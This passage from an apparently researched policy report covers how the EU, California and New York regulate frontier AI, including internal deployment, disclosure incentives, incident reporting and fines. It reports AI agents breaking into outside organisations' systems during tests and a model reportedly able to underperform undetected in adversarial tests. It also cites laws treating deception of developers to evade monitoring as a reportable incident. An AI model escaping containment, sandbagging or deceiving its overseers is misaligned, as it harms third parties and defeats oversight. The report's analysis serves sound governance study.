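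| Research use begins, February | Risk review if the use is "extensive". Internal-use risks go into the next confidential summary | Disputed. Full duties for the model if this counts as putting a system into service in the EU, otherwise the development exemption continues | Same duty, and no ban on internal use |
| Weekly fine-tuning, February to May | New disclosure only if a change meets the developer's own criteria. Summaries continue | Reassessment under the Code if the developer judges the changes material | Same duty |
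| Release, June | Public transparency report on or before the release date | Model Report to the AI Office, plus the Act's other duties for models on the market | No release unless the developer has complied |

New York's duties apply to the model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it in New York. If all the internal work takes place in California, most of those duties begin in June.

From February to the end of May, no provision in the table clearly requires the developer to publish anything about this particular model. California would probably receive one or two confidential summaries, which might discuss the risks of internal use without including any test results. The Commission would have known since training that a large model was coming, but not necessarily what it was doing.

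The June documents would describe a model that had been through about 17 rounds of fine-tuning. By then it might have helped design its successor, and blocking the older model's release would not undo that work. If the company never released the model, the last row of the table would not apply.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

In October 2026, a narrower dispute arose over models that companies were still testing. The AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents got into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases the first test of how the EU would enforce its AI rules.

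Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the EU could enforce the Act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

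Both statements make legal duties depend on an effect on the EU market, although they sound contradictory. On this view, testing is exempt until its consequences reach that market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. His reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, because putting a system into service means supplying it for use, and a developer that loses control of an agent has not supplied it to anyone.

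Some of the Act's supporters agree with him about its limits. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said in September that the law does not cover research, testing or development. They want to close this gap. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* quotes them in French as saying that it leaves people and businesses in Europe at the mercy of "dangerous experiments".

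The Commission also has some textual arguments. The Article 2(8) exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market or enters service, so it is a weaker defence for a company testing a model it already sells in Europe. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

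For a model that has never been on sale, Scannell probably has the better reading of the text. The Commission's reading may fit the Act's purpose better, because an attack by an unreleased model can do as much damage as one by a released model. A court would have to decide how much weight to give that purpose against the exemption.

Even if the Commission won, it could enforce the Act only after something had escaped and affected the EU. Its comparison with a virus points to the weakness of this approach, because governments impose containment rules on laboratories before a dangerous virus gets out. The AI Office does ask about precautions before an escape, including whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A developer could answer that question without accepting that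 the Act gives the AI Office authority over its tests.

### Other places to draw the line

Legislators could tie legal duties to how a company uses a model internally. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can access sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria are closely related to the sources of danger, but regulators would have to get the facts from the company.

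A threshold based on the total computing power spent running a model would be easier to check and harder to evade, but cruder. It might cover a harmless model that sorts millions of documents and miss a dangerous one that does little work. Legislators could instead have duties begin when a model shows particular abilities, such as sophisticated deception, though a company might then train its models to do well on the relevant tests without making them safer.

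Stix and colleagues recommend that developers write a system card before internal deployment and share critical information with selected employees and government agencies. They suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return. Companies reasonably fear that their trade secrets would leak, and an agency would need secure facilities and qualified staff to receive the material. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drugs already handle confidential information of this kind.

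In the 2027 example, such a card would be due before the research began in February, about four months before the public report. The developer would still decide what to put in it.

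## Why companies disclose less than regulators need

A developer that writes its own system card can leave out information it doesn't want to disclose. Sometimes it has a good reason, such as keeping attackers from learning how its safeguards work, but sometimes it just wants to avoid a lawsuit or bad publicity.

### Reasons to withhold information

Copying a training method costs a rival much less than discovering one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* that OpenAI published far more technical detail when it was mainly a research lab. By October 2023, the company had openly declined to be transparent about GPT-4, then its leading model, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

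Facts about internal use are sensitive for the same reason. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that competitors could learn of a new training run from details of how a developer divides its computing power. Competitors might also respond to signs of faster automation by speeding up their own, which would be bad for both the public and the company.

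Lawyers worry about written admissions. If a developer publishes a finding that its model gives dangerous advice and someone later gets hurt, the finding helps prove that the company knew. Disclosing training data carries a similar risk, and Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. Small open-source teams had published theirs, and Blankvoort and colleagues passed four of the five summaries they assessed, so the work involved was probably not what stopped the larger companies. The Commission could not yet fine developers for failing to publish a summary.

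A private US company must file public financial reports for investors once it has $10 million in assets and either 2,000 registered shareholders or 500 who are not "accredited" (roughly, wealthy or professional) investors. Shares that employees receive as pay mostly don't count. In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini objects that a company that valuable can therefore tell the public almost nothing, and proposes also basing the requirement on valuation or revenue.

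Listing shares can both increase and reduce what a company discloses. A prospectus must describe material risks, so Anthropic had to put some in writing when it published one in October. But investors can sue over misleading statements, which encourages lawyers to choose broad warnings over specific test results. A worrying result just before a listing could also lower the share price, which gives the company a reason to withhold it.

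Security is a simpler reason to withhold information. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. Details of its internal monitoring could help an attacker, or even a model trying to evade oversight.

Finally, a company that publishes a poor result risks looking worse than rivals that kept quiet about theirs. If two models are equally useful to hackers and only one developer reports it, journalists will write about that developer. Companies may prefer silence even when their products are good and disclosure costs nothing, because better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price, which intensifies competition and lowers profits (Hotz and Xiao 2006). This effect would apply to safety information only if customers chose models partly on safety.

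### Legitimate and convenient secrecy

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the economist Ronald Dye calls information proprietary if releasing it could change a company's future earnings, and nonproprietary if releasing it would only change its share price.

This distinction isn't enough to decide which secrets the public should respect. If a test showed that a model gives attackers serious help, its developer could lose customers by publishing the result, so the result is proprietary in Dye's sense. But those customers would leave because they had learned something true about the product.

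A better way to judge a company's case for secrecy is to ask how disclosure would cause harm. Secrecy is legitimate if disclosure would let someone copy the company's work, steal its model or get around its safeguards, but merely convenient if disclosure would only let customers, courts or officials respond to accurate information about a risk. Many documents contain both sorts of information. A test report might include the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard, which the company should keep secret, and the percentage of attempts that succeeded, which it could usually publish.

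A regulator can test why a company is withholding information by offering to receive it in confidence. A company that fears rivals or thieves should accept if it trusts the agency's security. If it still refuses, it is probably more worried about what the agency would do with the information. The test isn't perfect, because agencies suffer leaks and hacks, and a court might order them to hand over their files.

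### When silence pays

In theory, companies might disclose everything without a law requiring it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument for this in 1981. Suppose every model has a safety score, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (safest). Each company knows its score and can prove it at no cost.

If only companies scoring above 0.9 publish, outsiders will assume that the silent companies average 0.45. A company scoring 0.7 then gains by publishing. Once every company above 0.45 has published, the average for the silent ones drops to 0.225, so more of them have a reason to publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

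Sellers in real markets often stay silent anyway. Why they do so is one of the main theoretical questions in Dranove and Jin's (2010) review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. Dye's explanation is that outsiders may not know whether a company has any evidence, so a company with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test.

Let p be the probability that a company holds evidence, and t the score below which it stays silent. A company that scores exactly t must do equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, so t has to equal the average score that outsiders expect from a silent company. Silent companies consist of:

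- companies with no evidence, which make up a share 1 − p of all companies and average 1/2
- companies hiding a score below t, which make up a share pt and average t/2

Setting t equal to the weighted average of these gives

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

which simplifies to pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

The formula gives these results:

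| Chance that a company holds evidence (p) | Scores that stay hidden | Share of companies that are silent | Share of silent companies hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | Below 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | Below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | Below 1/11 | 10% | 90% |

At p = 0.75, outsiders expect a silent company to score 1/3. Companies hiding a result average 1/6, so silence makes them look twice as safe as they are. Outsiders also assign 1/3 to companies that really have no evidence, whose models average 1/2, so these companies look less safe than they are.

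Even when outsiders are 99% sure that a company holds evidence, the company withholds scores below 1/11. A safety regulator needs these scores most because they are the worst results.

Mandatory testing would change this by raising p. If the law required every developer to run a particular test, and officials could confirm that each had done so, p would be 1 for that test and t would fall to 0. In Dye's model, companies would then publish every result even if the law didn't require it, because no company could claim it hadn't run the test.

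That conclusion depends on disclosure being free. In a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, every company holds evidence, but publishing it has a cost, c, so companies with scores below a threshold, t, don't publish. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the condition in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* works out to t = 2c as long as c is below 1/2. If publishing costs a company as much as a drop of 0.1 in its score, it will withhold any score below 0.2, even though everyone knows it has run the test. Lawsuits and copying make disclosure expensive for AI developers, so a duty to test would need a matching duty to report the results, at least in confidence.

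A company that must report its findings but doesn't have to test can avoid bad results by not looking for them. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely.

Dye's model also rests on several other assumptions:

- A company can withhold a result but cannot fake one. In practice, this takes an auditor or a real threat of legal action.
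- Outsiders know p, and p is the same whether the result would be good or bad.
- A company with no evidence cannot prove that it has none.
- A company cares only about what outsiders think of it now.
- Outsiders act on their suspicions.

The last assumption holds better for investors than for regulators. An investor can sell on suspicion alone, but an agency usually needs evidence before it can act, so a company that stays silent may face milder consequences from its regulator than from its shareholders.

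Smith notes that managers disclose bad financial news more often than these models predict, perhaps to build a reputation for honesty or to avoid lawsuits over late disclosure. OpenAI's admission that Astra could underperform in adversarial tests without being detected may be an example. The figures in the table therefore illustrate how the incentive works, not how much AI companies hide.

Dye's explanation for companies' silence, that outsiders are unsure whether the evidence exists, can't account for every case. Outsiders can be sure that OpenAI knows how much computing power it used to train its models, yet the company doesn't disclose the figure. Smith considers the costs of disclosure a better explanation in cases like this. Dye's explanation fits dangerous-capability tests better, because outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has run a particular test.

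### What companies publish

The best measure of public disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, and companies could challenge the results.

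The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

The drop from 2024 is probably smaller than it looks, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Companies' willingness to take part is better evidence of a decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers contacted a different mix of companies, but only half of the 14 that took part in 2024 did so again. There were also direct reversals, such as AI21 Labs withholding figures on computing and energy use that it had disclosed the year before.

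Among the main categories, companies scored worst on the properties of their training data, averaging 15%. They averaged 25% on usage data and 26% on computing power, where OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero. Developers already know most of these facts or could easily find them out, which suggests that companies withhold them mainly because they expect disclosure to hurt them.

Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues point out that capability scores help to sell a model, whereas risk results may invite lawsuits. Outsiders also can't easily check what companies do publish, since only IBM released enough code and prompts for others to repeat its risk evaluations.

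Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide spread of scores that secrecy is largely a choice, and IBM's score supports this. But IBM has less to lose from disclosure. It put the total cost of its Granite model at about $10 million, tiny by frontier standards, so a detailed account of how it built the model would be worth much less to a rival than one from OpenAI or Google.

In their answers on security, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Companies can evidently publish a general description of their security measures without unacceptable harm.

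In an earlier comparison of seven models, ARI suggested that start-ups were more secretive because they depended on selling access to their models, while Google and Meta had other income. But Meta's score in the index halved between 2024 and 2025, leaving it below OpenAI, which counts against this explanation.

The index is only a rough guide for a safety regulator. It measures public disclosure, so a company could score badly while telling officials a great deal in confidence. It also gives water use the same weight as risk evaluations. It covers models that companies chose as their flagships in May 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect.

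### What companies could disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues propose questions for developers to answer about the models they use internally. The questions also cover models that a company sells, if it uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data. The table summarises the proposals.

| Subject | Examples | What outsiders would learn | Risk to the company | Suggested remedy |
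|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tasks, share of internal computing that goes to internal models | How quickly the company is automating its research | Rivals learn its strategy or speed up their own work | Publish after a delay or in summary, and give regulators the figures |
| Usage | Tasks, time a model works without human direction | How much damage an error could do | Reveals valuable working methods or weak supervision | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
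| Safeguards | Monitoring methods, results of attempts to defeat them | Whether the protections work | Attackers find weak points | Redact details and use secure file transfer |
| Governance | Banned uses, number of staff with access | Who controls the model and what insiders could do | Embarrassment over poor internal rules | Keep detailed reviews confidential |

Confidential reports can deal with most of the risks from rivals and attackers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such reports help much less when a company's own supervision is weak, because officials may still object to what they read. Charnock and colleagues also think it is in a company's interest to find these problems early. That is probably true of problems the company can fix easily, but less so of those that would force it to slow its research.

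If companies can't answer every question, the authors would start with these:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to its internal models?
- What proportion of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The list leaves out the most commercially sensitive subjects, such as how companies divide their computing power, which should make it easier for them to accept. But only the last question requires a number, and a company could answer the others with general descriptions that an official would struggle to prove wrong.

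Charnock and colleagues want a new report at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. They admit that outsiders would find these reports hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a false statement would stay on record. That deterrent works only if someone eventually discovers the statement was false, which is less likely for a model the company never releases.

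### Reasons to disclose, and to ask for regulation

Some commercial pressures favour openness. The three highest scorers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and tests. But Amazon was also in this group and scored only 39, so selling to businesses doesn't guarantee transparency.

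Openness can also help companies recruit, because many researchers want to publish their work and some won't join a company they consider careless. Insurers could demand test results before covering a developer, but they would normally receive the results in confidence, and they have little reason to ask about disasters so large that the policy would not pay for most of the damage.

A company may also support disclosure rules because they would cost its competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Charnock and colleagues expect most reporting costs to come at the start, and later reports to be fairly cheap for developers that already produce system cards and safety evaluations. An established developer could therefore comply more easily than a newcomer. California limits this effect by applying its heavier duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above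 $500 million.

A developer could also have a less cynical reason to ask for regulation. It might be willing to publish its test results if its rivals did the same, but not if it had to go first. A law requiring every developer to publish results from the same tests would remove the disadvantage of going first. It would also make the results easier to compare, which a company that expected to do well would welcome.

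Companies may also want a national law to replace state laws, especially one weaker than the strictest of them. A good test of their support is what a proposal would require them to reveal or give up. Anthropic supported SB 53, but it already published a safety framework and system cards, so the law's public disclosure rules required little more of it. Amodei's later proposal to let authorities block training and internal use would require the company to give up much more, though it would also apply to its rivals.

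## What regulators can demand by law, and what limits their powers

Officials in the European Union and California can already compel frontier developers to hand over certain documents, and New York's officials will be able to from 1 January 2027. The European Commission can also press a company to withdraw a model from the European market, with a large fine if it refuses. As of early December 2026, no regulator in the EU or the US has an express power to stop a training run.

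### Who can demand what

The table covers the main powers in force or enacted. It leaves out Illinois SB 315, which follows California's pattern.

| Who | What it can demand, and from whom | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act Articles 91 and 92 | Documents, information and access for testing, from companies with general-purpose models on the EU market | Date set in each request | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
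| European Commission, AI Act Article 93 | Compliance, safety measures, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Case by case | Same |
| EU AI Office, AI Act Article 55 | Serious-incident reports, from developers of models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | Same |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, release reports, summaries of internal-use risks and incident reports, mostly from large frontier developers | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
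| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement that registers the company | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Statement: before operating in New York, then every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
| FTC | Written reports, documents and testimony, from most US companies | Date set in each order | Court order to comply, plus a small daily penalty for overdue special reports |
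| State attorneys general | Documents and testimony, under consumer protection laws | Date set in each subpoena | Court order to comply; fines vary by state |
| Committees of Congress | Documents and testimony | Date set in each subpoena | Prosecution for contempt, if the Justice Department brings a case |

The European powers go furthest. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to produce its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, through a software interface or with access to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to help. The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, 27 days after its enforcement powers began, according to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq.

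That briefing describes wider powers over AI systems than over models. When the AI Office investigates a system, such as a chatbot, that a company has built on its own model, it can inspect the company's premises and interview people. The briefing mentions no such powers for models alone. An investigator examining a model that runs only in an American data centre would probably have to rely on documents and remote access, if the Act covered the model at all.

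US federal officials rely on powers that Congress created long before frontier models existed. The FTC can order companies to file special reports even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024, it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The penalty for ignoring an order is less than $1,000 a day and starts only 30 days after a formal notice, though a court can also order the company to comply.

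State attorneys general can subpoena documents and then sue, as California's did in November. Congressional subpoenas may soon matter more. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) says companies should expect the new Democratic majorities to ask them how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards. A committee can publish embarrassing documents but can't order a company to change anything.

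### Which incidents companies have to report

California and New York define a reportable "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes actual harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain types.
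- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the first definition, a thief could copy the weights of the world's most capable model and its developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face caused no publicly known injuries and far less than $1 billion in known damage. It could therefore count only as deception, but OpenAI could argue that its agents had attacked an outside company without deceiving OpenAI.

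Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to send an initial report within two days of learning that their model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit the five-day category fairly easily, if the AI Act applied to the model.

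If a company discovers a qualifying incident on 1 March, it has to tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. California counts from discovery, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also starts the clock when a developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This means a company can't gain time in New York by putting off a formal finding.

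Both laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue, but their main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million. A start-up that trained a very powerful model and hid an incident would break the law without facing these fines.

### Who can order a company to stop

The EU comes closest to giving a regulator this power. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission "may request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Despite the word "request", Article 101 allows a fine for refusing.

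All these measures concern the market, so they don't obviously cover training. The Commission can also request "mitigation measures" if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It might argue that these include a pause in training, but a developer would have good grounds to contest this. A negotiated pause is easier to imagine, because the AI Office can open talks with a developer before requesting anything. If the developer then offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

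In the United States, an agency or attorney general would normally have to persuade a judge to order a company to delete a model. The FTC has sometimes obtained deletion through settlements. In 2021, for example, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos, after the FTC alleged that it had misled people about its use of their data. This case would be a poor precedent for action against a dangerous model whose developer had trained it lawfully and described it honestly.

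New York's law bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only matters such as the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, and the law sets no safety test for filing one. The daily penalty for operating without a statement adds up to $365,000 a year. New York's attorney general might also ask a court to stop a persistent breach under the state's general law against illegal business conduct, but the company could end the case by filing the form.

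The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. The final version, negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul while the industry lobbied against the bill, has no such ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

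### What the fines are worth

In a simple model of deterrence, a company gains G by breaking a rule and faces an expected penalty of p × F, where p is the chance of detection and F is the fine. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if p × F is greater than G, or equivalently if p is greater than G/F.

OpenAI is a useful example because of its size. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Such figures usually multiply recent monthly income by twelve, and this one is unaudited. The AI Act bases its fines on turnover in the previous financial year, which for a fast-growing company will be much lower than its current annualized revenue. OpenAI's finance chief put the equivalent figure for 2025 at just over $20 billion, so the table shows both.

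Suppose a company would save $20 million by hiding an incident:

| Rule | Maximum fine | Expected penalty if p is 10% | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | None is high enough |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | None is high enough |
| AI Act, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $60 million | 3.3% |
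| AI Act, turnover of $70 billion | $2.1 billion | $210 million | 0.95% |

A company with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes. The maximum European fine would equal 11 days of its revenue.

These fines are upper limits. California sets the amount by the severity of the violation, and a European fine has to be proportionate. But SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court that treated every missing document and false statement as a separate violation could reach a much larger total. It would still take 20 maximum fines, and certainty of being caught, to match the $20 million gain.

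Besides the fine, a company found to have lied about a catastrophic risk could face lawsuits from investors and lose business customers. If SB 53 deters companies at all, it probably does so through these consequences, which means it works best on companies that care about their reputation. Even a large European fine won't deter a company that believes the Act doesn't cover its model, or that no one will find out.

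### Thresholds that models can slip under

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. This threshold is easy to state in advance and spares small companies, but it is only a stand-in for danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Suppose a model needs 5 × 10^26 operations today, and each year new methods cut the requirement to a third. Two years later, another company could train an equally capable model with about 5.6 × 10^25 operations, and SB 53 would not cover that model.

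Developers can also shift computing to uses that don't count toward the legal thresholds. California's law counts the original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It doesn't mention the computing that a large model uses to write training material for a smaller one, but a recital to the AI Act does. Neither law's threshold counts the computing a finished model uses to produce answers, although letting it run longer before answering can make it considerably more capable.

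The leading developers are unlikely to fall below the compute thresholds by training more efficiently, because they tend to use any compute they save to train a bigger model. The gap matters more for companies a year or two behind them. In the EU, the Commission can partly close it by designating a model below the threshold of 10^25 operations as a systemic risk on other grounds. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

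### Foreign developers and trade secrets

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters, as the European Commission explains in its guidance. But a Chinese developer with no European offices or assets could refuse to pay a fine, and Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without permission. The Commission could still restrict sales, which would work if customers reach the model through a website. If the developer has published the weights, though, a recall can't retrieve the copies people already have.

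American companies are easier to fine because they earn so much in Europe. They can keep a model out of the EU, but they lose customers if they do.

Trade-secret law affects what officials can publish more than what they can receive. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers redact trade secrets from their public documents. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 gives officials no simple way to request that version, so the attorney general would probably need a subpoena.

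Governments are careful about revealing companies' trade secrets because the law can treat those secrets as property. The US Supreme Court held this in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to a federal agency. If an agency promises to keep trade secrets confidential and then reveals them, it may owe the company compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. A state that wanted to publish a frontier developer's training methods would face a similar lawsuit, even if, like Massachusetts, it had good public health reasons.

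### Compelled speech and surprise inspections

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech from people and companies. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to disclose in his advertisements that clients might owe costs if they lost. Governments can fairly easily require the disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information of this kind. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court refused to apply that lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

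In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California decided two cases more closely related to AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled that the state probably couldn't make social media companies explain how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a rule that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court didn't accept that the assessments' confidentiality exempted the rule from the First Amendment.

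A frontier developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject, catastrophic risk. California could reasonably reply that the 2024 cases concerned companies' judgments about other people's speech, while SB 53 concerns physical dangers from a company's own product, such as help with a biological weapon. A court might accept either argument. A legislature worried about losing such a case could ask for facts instead, such as which tests a company ran and what scores the model got. These facts would also be more useful to a regulator than a description of how the company manages risk, but the company would be keener to keep them secret.

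The Fourth Amendment limits inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. *New York v. Burger* (1987) applied an existing exception for "closely regulated" industries to vehicle dismantlers. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four such industries (alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard) and declined to add hotels.

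AI development is unlikely to become the fifth industry that the US Supreme Court treats as closely regulated enough to inspect without a warrant, because its history of regulation is short. But an inspector can get an administrative warrant without evidence of a crime, so needing one usually means only delay and the loss of surprise. Those could matter in AI, where a company can alter a model or its permissions in minutes.

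Demands for documents face a much lower barrier. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order for reports, reasoning that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that a company is obeying the law. The demand must be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. The Constitution therefore allows American regulators to demand a wide range of information, if a legislature gives them the authority and they know what to ask about.

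### Federal attempts to override state law

Companies complain that they could soon face dozens of different state rulebooks. Congress can solve this by pre-emption, which means passing a federal law that displaces state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz and others also failed to attach pre-emption to that year's defence bill, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). The main objection to the moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing", Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call.

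President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who pointed out that an executive order can't block states.

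DeSantis was right about the law. The order left SB 53 in force, and the administration still needed a judge to strike down any state law. It plans to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, but *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument harder to win. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though most of the affected farms were in other states. By May 2026, the Justice Department had set up its task force, but the Commerce Department's review had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

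Political pressure may have achieved more. In February, the White House wrote to a Republican leader in Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the administration with helping to stop it. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

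The industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, in his run for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the opposing side. Such spending can also influence legislators who are never targeted, because they can see what happened to Bores, but that effect is almost impossible to measure. The spending evidently didn't keep AI out of the 2026 campaign. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

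### Congress after the November elections

Congress has been slow even with bills that both parties support. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

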